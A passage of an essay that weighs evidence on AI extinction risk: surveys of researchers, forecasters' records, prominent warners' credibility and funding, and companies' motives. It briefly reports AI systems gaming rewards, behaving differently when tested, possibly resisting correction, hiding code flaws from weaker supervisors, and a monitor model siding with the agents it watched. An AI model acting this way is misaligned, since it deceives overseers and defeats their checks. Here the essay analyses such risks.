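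An invented example shows how the same answers can produce such different figures. Suppose ten researchers put the probability of catastrophe at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 50 and 80 percent. The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The answers add up to 168, so the mean is 16.8 percent. Four of the ten put the probability at 10 percent or more. A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent risk, that the average estimate is about 17 percent, or that four in ten researchers see at least a 10 percent risk.

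If the two most worried researchers lowered their answers to 20 percent each, the median and the share giving at least 10 percent wouldn't change, but the mean would fall to 7.8 percent. The median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried researchers are, while a few extreme answers can dominate the mean. Someone who trusted all ten researchers equally should still use the mean as her own estimate. The share giving at least 10 percent shows that the worry isn't confined to a few people.

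### Surveys since then

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". When the researchers answered, the best agents could manage tasks of only a few minutes.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey that asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the results, published as *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and jobs (7 percent). Asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87 percent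 thought the benefits equalled or outweighed the risks.

The two teams have criticized each other's work. O'Donovan and his colleagues object that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as prophets and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that O'Donovan's team had a response rate of 4 percent and left out a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan's team gives the rate as 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed were 4.3 percent of those invited.

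Their results don't contradict each other, though. A woman may think there is a 5 percent chance that her house will burn down and still say that the mortgage worries her most. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. Their question doesn't support that conclusion, because people who had to name one worry weren't denying the others. The answers do show that extinction takes up a far larger share of the public debate than of researchers' own concerns.

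In a smaller recent AAAI survey of 475 people, cited by the London team, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also smaller, asked 272 experts to pick the three areas, out of 24, where they were most concerned about harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5 percent. Dangerous capabilities in AI itself got 21.6 percent. Random picks would have given each area 12.5 percent, so these experts had no dominant fear. Because the question stopped at 2030, it also missed the concerns of anyone who expects the worst harm later in the 2030s.

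Researchers close to the most advanced systems seem more worried about the speed of AI progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers may know more, or they may have joined because they already believed in rapid progress. They also have shares that are worth more if they are right.

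*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This is a stronger demand than anything in the earlier surveys, but it doesn't show that these researchers expect extinction, since they might want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or unemployment.

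### Can the surveys be trusted?

Eighty-five percent of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey didn't answer, and they may have been less worried than those who did. For example, if 250 of every 1,000 researchers invited give extinction at least a 10 percent chance, and 24 percent of them reply compared with 12 percent of the others, the team receives replies from 60 worried researchers and 90 others. The worried group would then make up 40 percent of respondents but only 25 percent of the researchers invited.

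At least one prominent sceptic declined to take part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and opted out because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" point of view.

To guard against this, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress and offered respondents $50. Of those who answered any questions, 95 percent reached the end. The most convincing check is to look at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out such a survey, and their median was also 5 percent. So a large number of committed activists among the respondents can't explain the median, though it could explain part of the mean, which depends more on very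 high estimates.

Samples that really are self-selected give quite different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 percent to almost the same question before the speakers began. Petitions are even harder to interpret. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 open letter about controlling the speed of AI development, has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, but nobody counted the colleagues who read it and decided not to sign.

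Wording also changes the answers, sometimes illogically. In 2023, some respondents estimated the chance that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 percent, twice the 5 percent median for AI advances in general. But inability to control AI is only one of the ways that AI advances could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the overall probability.

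The dates vary more. Grace and her colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although they should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as an example of how strongly framing affects such forecasts. It also notes that the median for tasks had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it became 13 years earlier in one year.

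An experiment by the economist Ezra Karger and his colleagues found an even larger effect. They gave some respondents examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts answers that people who mean "almost never" would write 0 or 1 percent, not 5, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. That is reasonable, but the 5 percent figure is still a rough estimate, as AI Impacts itself says. It also admits that many respondents may have had severe disempowerment in mind, not literal extinction.

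The surveys do refute the claim that only outsiders and company executives take the danger seriously. Thousands of people who build or study these systems think the probability of disaster is higher than passengers would accept for a plane crash.

### Trained forecasters

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at predicting its future. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some amateurs, whom he called superforecasters, consistently beat other people at forecasting political and economic events. In 2022 he and Karger ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various risks estimated the chance of several catastrophes, debated their estimates and revised them. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' was 3 percent.

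The superforecasters had proved their skill and had no career in AI risk to protect, so in 2022 there was good reason to prefer their forecasts. But their record was on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and they have since done badly on the tournament's short-term questions. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6 percent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard.

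The experts were too cautious as well. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger and Tetlock's organization, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at about 81 percent or higher, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or lower. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's model solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, about a year after the survey.

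The superforecasters' extinction figure depended partly on their expectation of slow progress, so such errors give them reason to raise it. The errors don't show that the figure is too low by the same factor, because AI could advance much faster than they expected and still be safe.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a panel of experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20 percent chance that growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with more efficient algorithms, would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are about different events, but they suggest that people inside AI companies expect a larger change than the panel did.

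### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks such warnings are foolish.

Hinton worked for Google from 2013 until May 2023, when he resigned at 75 so that he could speak about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His main reason was that digital minds can share what they learn. A thousand copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then combine the changes to their connections, whereas a person has to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. He also points out that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling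 a more intelligent one.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a list that gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction as 50 percent. In public he has more often put it at 10 to 20 percent. He has explained that his own impression is above 50 percent, but he lowers it because other experts are less worried. That is sensible, but it means that expert opinions are not independent, so a survey that counts them separately will make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Hinton has also been wrong about timing. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would be better at the job within five years.

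Bengio has spent his career at the University of Montreal, though he co-founded a start-up, Element AI, which was sold in 2020. In 2023 ChatGPT convinced him that human-level AI might be only 5 to 20 years away. He worries most about AI agents, because nobody knows how to make sure that a system with its own goals won't resist correction. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Such an AI could act as a check on agents. He depends on donors who are worried about AI, but he would probably have earned far more at a company.

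LeCun gave most of his arguments while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, a job he left at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs. He thinks language models lack even a house cat's understanding of the physical world and will never reach human-level intelligence. His company is building an alternative to them. He also argues that engineers will design advanced AI to obey built-in limits and will improve those limits gradually, as they did with jet engines.

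*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out some of his other reasons, from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. He also thinks that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that every new weapon in history has led to a defence.

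That argument works well against human criminals who use AI, but it works against misaligned AI only if the assistant is loyal. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that the model they used to read the agents' records often sided with the agents. LeCun's low opinion of language models has also become harder to defend as they have solved open problems in mathematics, though he may still be right about physical tasks.

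The suspicion that people warn about AI to help their employers doesn't fit these three very well. Hinton began his public warnings when he left Google, and the one who reassured the public worked for an AI company that wanted light regulation. Some warnings do come from inside the industry. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in saying that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and in urging governments to act.

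### The appeal to the Royal Society

Twelve days earlier, on 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. In their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* they expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and its implications for humanity, and stated that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported almost 200 signatories by the next day. Коваленко's *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, reported that the mathematicians wanted the society to publicly call the situation an emergency and use its authority to persuade the government and the media.

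The Oxford mathematician Ben Green explained the letter on his colleague Terence Tao's blog. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) wrote that people often ask whether the warnings are just hype from AI companies, and that mathematicians can see independently how fast the technology is moving. Tao supported the letter but wasn't eligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry.

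Excluding people with industry ties answered the charge of self-interest, but it also left out some of the mathematicians who know the systems best. The signatories' testimony is strong evidence that AI can now do work they had thought required a gifted human. This supports the premise that superintelligence may come soon. However, a number theorist has no special knowledge of whether such a machine would have bad goals or could defeat us.

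### Why informed people disagree

Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, and two people checked a sample of the results. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones, 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent of such pairs about jobs and 26 percent about AI's effects on human relationships.

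The two sides rarely disagreed about what AI can do today, and their values didn't differ much on extinction. LeCun considers human extinction unacceptable, and so does Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanently controlling a superintelligence is as impossible as perpetual motion. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an odd sample, chosen partly because they are interesting to listen to, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that convinced them. But if their disagreement is about forecasts and causes, evidence could in principle settle it.

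Discussion has so far not resolved the disagreement about AI risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them study each other's arguments for about two months. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. Their estimates of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The sceptics mostly expected powerful AI to take much longer to arrive and to change the world more slowly, so the pace of progress since then should worry them more than any argument they heard.

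## How credible are the four as witnesses?

Hawking and Rees had no special knowledge of AI, while Tegmark does research on it and Bostrom has studied its risks for more than twenty years. All four are better qualified to say that superintelligence could be dangerous than to say how soon it will come or how likely disaster is. None of them made his living selling AI, but Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, two rich investors in AI companies, helped fund their institutes.

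They also shouldn't count as four separate witnesses. Hawking and Tegmark wrote the 2014 article together, and Tegmark and Bostrom published a paper on doomsday risks in 2005. Tallinn co-founded both Rees's centre in Cambridge and Tegmark's institute, and Fortune (2020) calls him a prominent donor to Bostrom's. According to Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Katja Grace and others also began the project behind the surveys in which the typical AI researcher saw a 5 percent chance of disaster at Bostrom's institute. If three of the four took their concern from the other, their agreement isn't much better evidence than his opinion alone.

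### Expertise

Critics complain that the best-known warnings came from two cosmologists, a philosopher and a physicist who took up AI in mid-career, none of them an AI engineer. This is correct about Hawking and Rees but less fair to the other two.

Tegmark's group at MIT has worked mainly on machine learning since the late 2010s. In 2020 he and Silviu-Marian Udrescu published a program that finds the formula behind a table of numbers. It recovered all 100 equations they took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. In 2023 he and Wes Gurnee found that language models store the locations of cities and the dates of events in a form researchers can read fairly directly.

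Some of Tegmark's later work bears on the danger itself. In 2025 he and three students studied how well a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one in simple games. With a gap in skill that would let the stronger player win about 91 percent of chess games, supervision worked about half the time in a debating game, but only about a tenth of the time when the stronger system was hiding a flaw in computer code. Tegmark gave his 90 percent estimate of the existential threat when this research came out. So he has technical grounds for worrying, but drawing conclusions about the fate of humanity from such games takes many assumptions that skill with neural networks doesn't help him check.

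Ough reports that Bostrom's first degree covered AI, philosophy, mathematics and logic, and that he went on to study physics and computational neuroscience. He has never been an engineer, but he hired technical people. Sandberg (2024), a senior member of Bostrom's institute, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it took on two AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. One of them, Stuart Armstrong, later wrote a paper with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on how to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruption. Jan Leike, who also spent time at the institute, helped create the method companies use to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.

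Hawking's co-authors on his 2014 article also included a specialist, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook. But Hawking was speaking only for himself that December, when he went further and said that AI would take off on its own.

The lack of engineering experience matters more for some premises than for others. Physicists are well placed to judge whether matter could form a better thinker than the brain. A philosopher is well suited to judge whether an agent with a given goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because that is a problem in the logic of decisions. Engineers have a clear advantage in judging what goals a training method produces, and probably a smaller one in judging how soon superintelligence will arrive. Whether an AI could defeat humanity depends mostly on weapons, disease, computer security and politics, and the designer of a language model may know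 no more about these than Rees does.

People who build a technology can also be wrong about what is possible. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear experimenter of his time, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, who had done little nuclear research, thought of the chain reaction shortly afterwards. But Szilard couldn't have said which element would sustain the reaction or in what year someone would achieve it.

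### Predictions

Rees has the most testable record, because he bet that bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties by the end of 2020. Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with the loser to pay $400 to charity.

Covid then killed far more than a million people within six months. The two men quickly agreed that Rees had won if the virus came from a laboratory, but nobody could establish whether it had. In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that neither of them had expected such an ambiguous cause, so they hadn't written precise rules. They eventually borrowed a criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

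The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, went through the list in December 2024 and found that none of the 11 had taken that position. One was China's own agency and another, Public Health England, no longer existed. Ridley thought Rees had been right but would lose the bet anyway. Pinker also expected to win, but told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so by his own estimate Rees was probably right.

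Many specialists disagree with that estimate. In an article on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* page, 23 of the 27 original members of a World Health Organization advisory group report that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal origin. If they are right, Rees foresaw the size of the disaster but was wrong about its cause, which was the subject of the bet.

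Rees handled the bet well, whoever deserved the $400. He gave a number and a deadline, and accepted a criterion that made it hard for him to win. He also didn't claim special knowledge. Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID* quotes a 2021 article by Rees and Pinker that describes Rees as a non-expert who "fervently hoped to lose". This suggests that he doesn't need the disasters he predicts to happen, though it doesn't make him an authority on AI.

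His more famous forecast, that civilization had at best even odds of surviving the century, is much harder to score. If the risk were the same every year, even odds of lasting from 2003 to 2100 would mean a risk of about 0.7 percent a year, and an 85 percent chance of reaching 2026. Civilization's survival so far is therefore hardly any evidence against him.

The same book included some dangers that now look remote. *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (Yetman, 2026) mentions runaway nanotechnology and the fear that a particle collider might produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into matter like themselves. Rees thought this unlikely but wanted public approval before physicists ran experiments that carried such a risk.

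Tegmark and Bostrom's joint paper of 2005 was about risks of this kind. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. The argument's weakness is that we could only be living on a planet that survived, even if most were destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most civilizations would be on planets that formed early, before something destroyed the rest, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that such a natural catastrophe happens to a planet less than once in a billion years.

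Two of the four examined another frightening possibility and calculated that people could more or less stop worrying about it. This makes their warnings about AI more credible, because a warning from someone who raises the alarm about everything gives no information.

Hawking was less selective in his warnings. *Every Way Stephen Hawking Predicted The World Ending* (Brame, 2025) is a whole article about them. In a 2010 television series he said that a visit by aliens might turn out as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. In November 2016 he thought humanity wouldn't survive another 1,000 years without leaving the Earth, and six months later the BBC promoted a documentary in which he said we would need to settle another planet within 100 years. The two figures may refer to slightly different things, but they look more like ways of conveying urgency than the results of a calculation.

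Hawking's worst exaggeration came in July 2017, when he told the BBC that Donald Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement could push the Earth towards becoming like Venus, with a temperature of 250 degrees and sulphuric acid rain. Climate scientists expect serious harm from warming, but nothing like that. Hawking's reputation therefore adds little weight to his warnings about dangers outside his own field.

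Within physics, Hawking was good at admitting mistakes. In 1990 he conceded a bet with Kip Thorne about whether a particular object was a black hole. In 2004 he decided that black holes don't destroy information, and gave John Preskill a baseball encyclopedia to settle a bet on the question. In 2012 he said he had lost a $100 bet because physicists had found the Higgs boson. New evidence or a new calculation changed his mind each time, but he didn't live to see anything comparable about superintelligence.

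Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains more predictions about AI than anything by the others, and some were wrong. He wrote that if Go programs kept improving at their recent rate, they might beat the world's best player in about a decade. One beat Lee Sedol, among the strongest players in history, less than two years later. Bostrom also thought that the experts in his surveys underestimated the chance that human-level AI would arrive late. Both judgments now look too cautious about the speed of progress, which an alarmist would be more likely to overestimate.

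He also misjudged how AI would develop. The book has long discussions of simulating a scanned brain and selecting embryos for intelligence, neither of which has come close to producing a superintelligence. Bostrom didn't anticipate language models, which learn from human writing and could discuss ethics or follow a loosely worded request years before anyone thought them dangerous. In many of his examples, a machine follows its instructions so literally that the result is disastrous. Current AI systems usually understand what people want, though they don't always do it.

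Other parts of the book have lasted well. Bostrom expected AI systems to find unintended ways of scoring well, and to behave differently if they knew someone was testing them. Present systems do find such ways, and they can at least recognize many tests. He was also right to worry about competition. In a 2013 paper, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a mathematical model to show how teams racing to build AI could be tempted to skimp on safety. Bostrom's idea that one project might get far enough ahead to dictate the future is still untested, and the leading companies are only months apart.

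Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking. That is reasonable if he meant the central argument, but language models have made many of the book's details obsolete. Even a reader who trusts Bostrom's conceptual premises has reason to be more cautious about his picture of what the machines will be like.

Tegmark has made few forecasts that anyone can check. In October 2022, after Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, he estimated a one-in-six chance of an imminent global nuclear war. No such war followed, but he had put the chance of avoiding one at five in six, so the outcome is weak evidence about how well he forecasts.

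### Money

Bostrom was warning about superintelligence before there was much money in it. James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology, paid for Bostrom's institute when it opened in 2005. In its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and its largest early project was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Sandberg writes that the institute had to take on less relevant research to pay the bills, and the reinsurer Amlin later gave it £0.9 million to study risk in the insurance business. The institute's main funding sources together provided a little over £4 million in its first eleven years.

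The success of *Superintelligence* changed that. In 2015 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute gave researchers at Bostrom's institute $1.8 million of Musk's money in its first round of grants. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, then gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, over three times as much as it had raised in those eleven years. So Bostrom's warning did attract money to his institute, but too late to explain why he first gave the warning in 2002. The money could still have made him slower to drop it.

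Tegmark's Future of Life Institute owed its start to Musk and its later wealth to Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Buterin's 2021 donation was worth about $665 million on paper, according to the *Max Tegmark* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The institute's *Finances* page describes him as by far its largest donor, with no role in its decisions. The institute also states that it takes no money from large technology companies or from any company trying to build AGI, including Anthropic and Musk's company.

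In 2024 the Future of Life Institute raised $85,000 from individual and new donors but spent about $17 million. In 2025 it spent $46 million, including $5.8 million on media and outreach. An organization with such large reserves doesn't have to frighten donors to survive, but it can also keep campaigning for years after outsiders stop finding it convincing.

Some of the donors do have a stake in AI. Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, helped to found OpenAI at the end of 2015, and set up another AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed Tegmark's letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. A pause would clearly have helped a new company catch up with the leaders. That is a good reason to suspect Musk's motives for signing, but a poor reason to suspect Tegmark's, because Tegmark had nothing to sell if OpenAI stopped.

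Tallinn's position is more awkward for the institutes, because he has helped to run one of them throughout. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* profile lists him as a former investor director of DeepMind and an active investor in start-ups. In 2021 he led the first large investment in Anthropic. He is one of the five directors who decide the Future of Life Institute's positions. On its page for 2024, the institute named him as the only exception to its rule that donors don't influence those positions. In the newer version, it stresses that he is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

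Tallinn holds shares in Anthropic and could profit from rules that only established companies can afford to follow. But the institute's main demand is a prohibition on superintelligence, which would probably make those shares worth less, so he is unlikely to be campaigning mainly to protect his investment.

Rees's centre in Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also began with Tallinn's money. It then found two more sponsors, Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York. The Templeton World Charity Foundation later supported a project there on extreme technological risk. According to the EA Forum, the centre had also received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022. Much of that fund's money comes from Tallinn.

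The three institutes' published accounts don't show that any of the four owned shares in an AI company, though such accounts wouldn't normally list private investments. All four sold books. Bostrom and Tegmark also gained institutes to run, money to hire people and invitations to brief governments, which many academics want more than a higher salary. These rewards are an incentive to keep believing in the danger. But Hawking and Rees were famous long before they said anything about AI, and would have stayed famous without it.

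### Conduct

In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, wrote to an online discussion group that "Blacks are more stupid than whites". He said he liked the sentence and thought it true, and he used a racial slur in describing how other people would hear it. He published the email himself in January 2023, after learning someone else was about to.

The apology was only partly convincing. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom calls the message disgusting, repudiates it completely and says he apologized within 24 hours of sending it. But he also writes that it didn't represent his views even then, which is hard to reconcile with his having called the sentence true. He doesn't say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, only that the question is outside his expertise. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and told him that August that it didn't consider him a racist and thought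 his apology was sincere.

Critics connect the email with his work. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* points out that Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children, among the existential risks. He also wrote in that paper that evolution works too slowly for this to matter before technology overtakes it. The email is a fair reason to examine closely his views on which people and which futures are worth most. It has no bearing on the argument that a machine with the wrong goal would resist being switched off, because no premise of that argument compares one group of humans with another.

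Oxford closed his institute in April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and, when he asked about the email, said it had played no part. This is plausible because the philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds in 2020, over two years before the email came out. After the freeze, much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million remained unspent.

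Staff blamed the closure on bureaucracy, and joked about a unit of measurement called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant paid into their account. But a former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute constantly suffered for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who resigned in 2021, told Bostrom in his letter that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similarly large questions in the same faculty, outlived Bostrom's, so the subject alone doesn't explain the closure. We can learn a good deal from the closure about Bostrom as a manager, but very little about AI.

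The controversy at Tegmark's institute began with a letter he signed in 2022, telling a Swedish foundation that the institute had approved a $100,000 grant and would pay it once the foundation was registered. The editors of the website *Nya Dagbladet* ran the foundation. The Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that the site had published Holocaust revisionism and claims about a plot to replace Europe's population. Tegmark's brother, a journalist, had written for the site.

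When *Expo* asked about the grant in December, Tegmark replied that the institute had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia". The magazine showed him his letter, and he stopped answering. The institute later explained that his mother had died that day.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) describes a seven-step process in which the letter was the fourth step. It says that further checks led the institute to reject the application in November, before any journalist had called. The institute paid nothing, and it says that the brother wrote for the site unpaid and was not due to receive any money from the grant. It also admits that its first checks were inadequate and promises to make them stricter.

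There is no evidence that Tegmark shared the editors' politics, but his first answer to *Expo* was misleading, because his own letter had described the grant as approved. This matters slightly for an estimate like his 90 percent, where readers have to rely on his care and frankness, but not for his published research, which other people can repeat.

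## Do AI companies gain by saying their product could kill everyone?

AI companies probably gain something from warnings that AI could kill everyone, but there is little evidence that they gain much, and most of the people who give them seem sincere. Bostrom, Hawking, Tegmark and Rees could fairly easily answer the charge that their warnings were advertising, because none of them made a living selling AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who have both said that AI could wipe out humanity, can't give that answer because they do sell AI.

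### How a warning could help sales

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that the warnings work as a sales pitch, because a technology able to wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails". He thinks AI companies badly need such a pitch because AI is enormously expensive, the business model is still speculative, and the investments pay off only if people let AI into almost everything they do.

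But the power to cause a catastrophe is weak evidence that an AI system would be useful for everyday work such as writing email. Customers need a system that does what they ask, and the warnings are about systems that don't. Most of the warnings also concern future systems, so they are little help in judging this year's chatbots.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested a more plausible mechanism in Undark in 2023. People who hear that AI might end the world conclude that it must be extremely important and worry that their business, agency or classroom will be left behind without it. Politicians may decide that China mustn't develop it first. "Doomsaying is great marketing," Calo wrote, although he knew many of the people who had issued such a warning that spring and thought most of them were sincere.

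Seymour describes in Jacobin how the danger can become a reason to build the technology. The argument is that if careful people don't develop it, less careful people will, so anyone who is frightened should support the careful ones. Some investors have acted on this argument. It was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought, and Elon Musk was among the backers who pledged $1 billion. When Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, Jaan Tallinn, who had worried about extinction for years, led the first large investment. So fear helped both companies raise money when they were small, at least from people who shared it.

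Ball thinks the industry has deceived itself as well as the public. He says Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and now seems to believe it. In his view, the idea that AI could destroy the world flatters its makers, because it implies that only a special genius could build anything so dangerous. Marx concludes more modestly that the industry may not be the most trustworthy guide to where its technology is heading.

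These critics disagree about whether anybody is lying, and sometimes one critic gives two answers. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a reply by Leigh Phillips, quotes a post in which Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game". In his own essay that month, Seymour accepted that the Anthropic researchers were speaking in good faith. Phillips, who also writes from the left, finds the suspicion understandable after the hype about cryptocurrency and the metaverse, but doesn't think earlier false alarms prove that this one is false.

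A company could invent a danger it doesn't believe in. It could also hire people who do believe in the danger and let them talk, because their fear makes the product sound impressive. Or it could benefit from warnings it would rather nobody gave. Proof that the speakers are sincere would refute the accusation of lying, but a company can profit just as easily from sincere warnings.

### "Too dangerous to release"

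Critics often cite OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing fairly convincingly for several paragraphs. OpenAI released only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Newspapers reported that the program was too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

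OpenAI was worried that dishonest people would misuse GPT-2, not that it would cause human extinction. But the warning was very good advertising, since few people outside the field would otherwise have heard of the model. The delay doesn't seem to have protected anyone from much, because two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

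Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, in the middle of the staged release. A critic could say the publicity helped bring in the money, but Microsoft also gained a large cloud computing customer, and nobody outside the two companies can say how much the headlines mattered.

Amodei directed OpenAI's research at the time. Alexander describes him as anxious to the point of paranoia, always insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. If so, he wasn't staging a stunt, but he did overestimate the danger. Much stronger language models have since become available to everyone without causing the widespread trouble that OpenAI imagined from this one.

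### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, said in a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, more than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, signed too.

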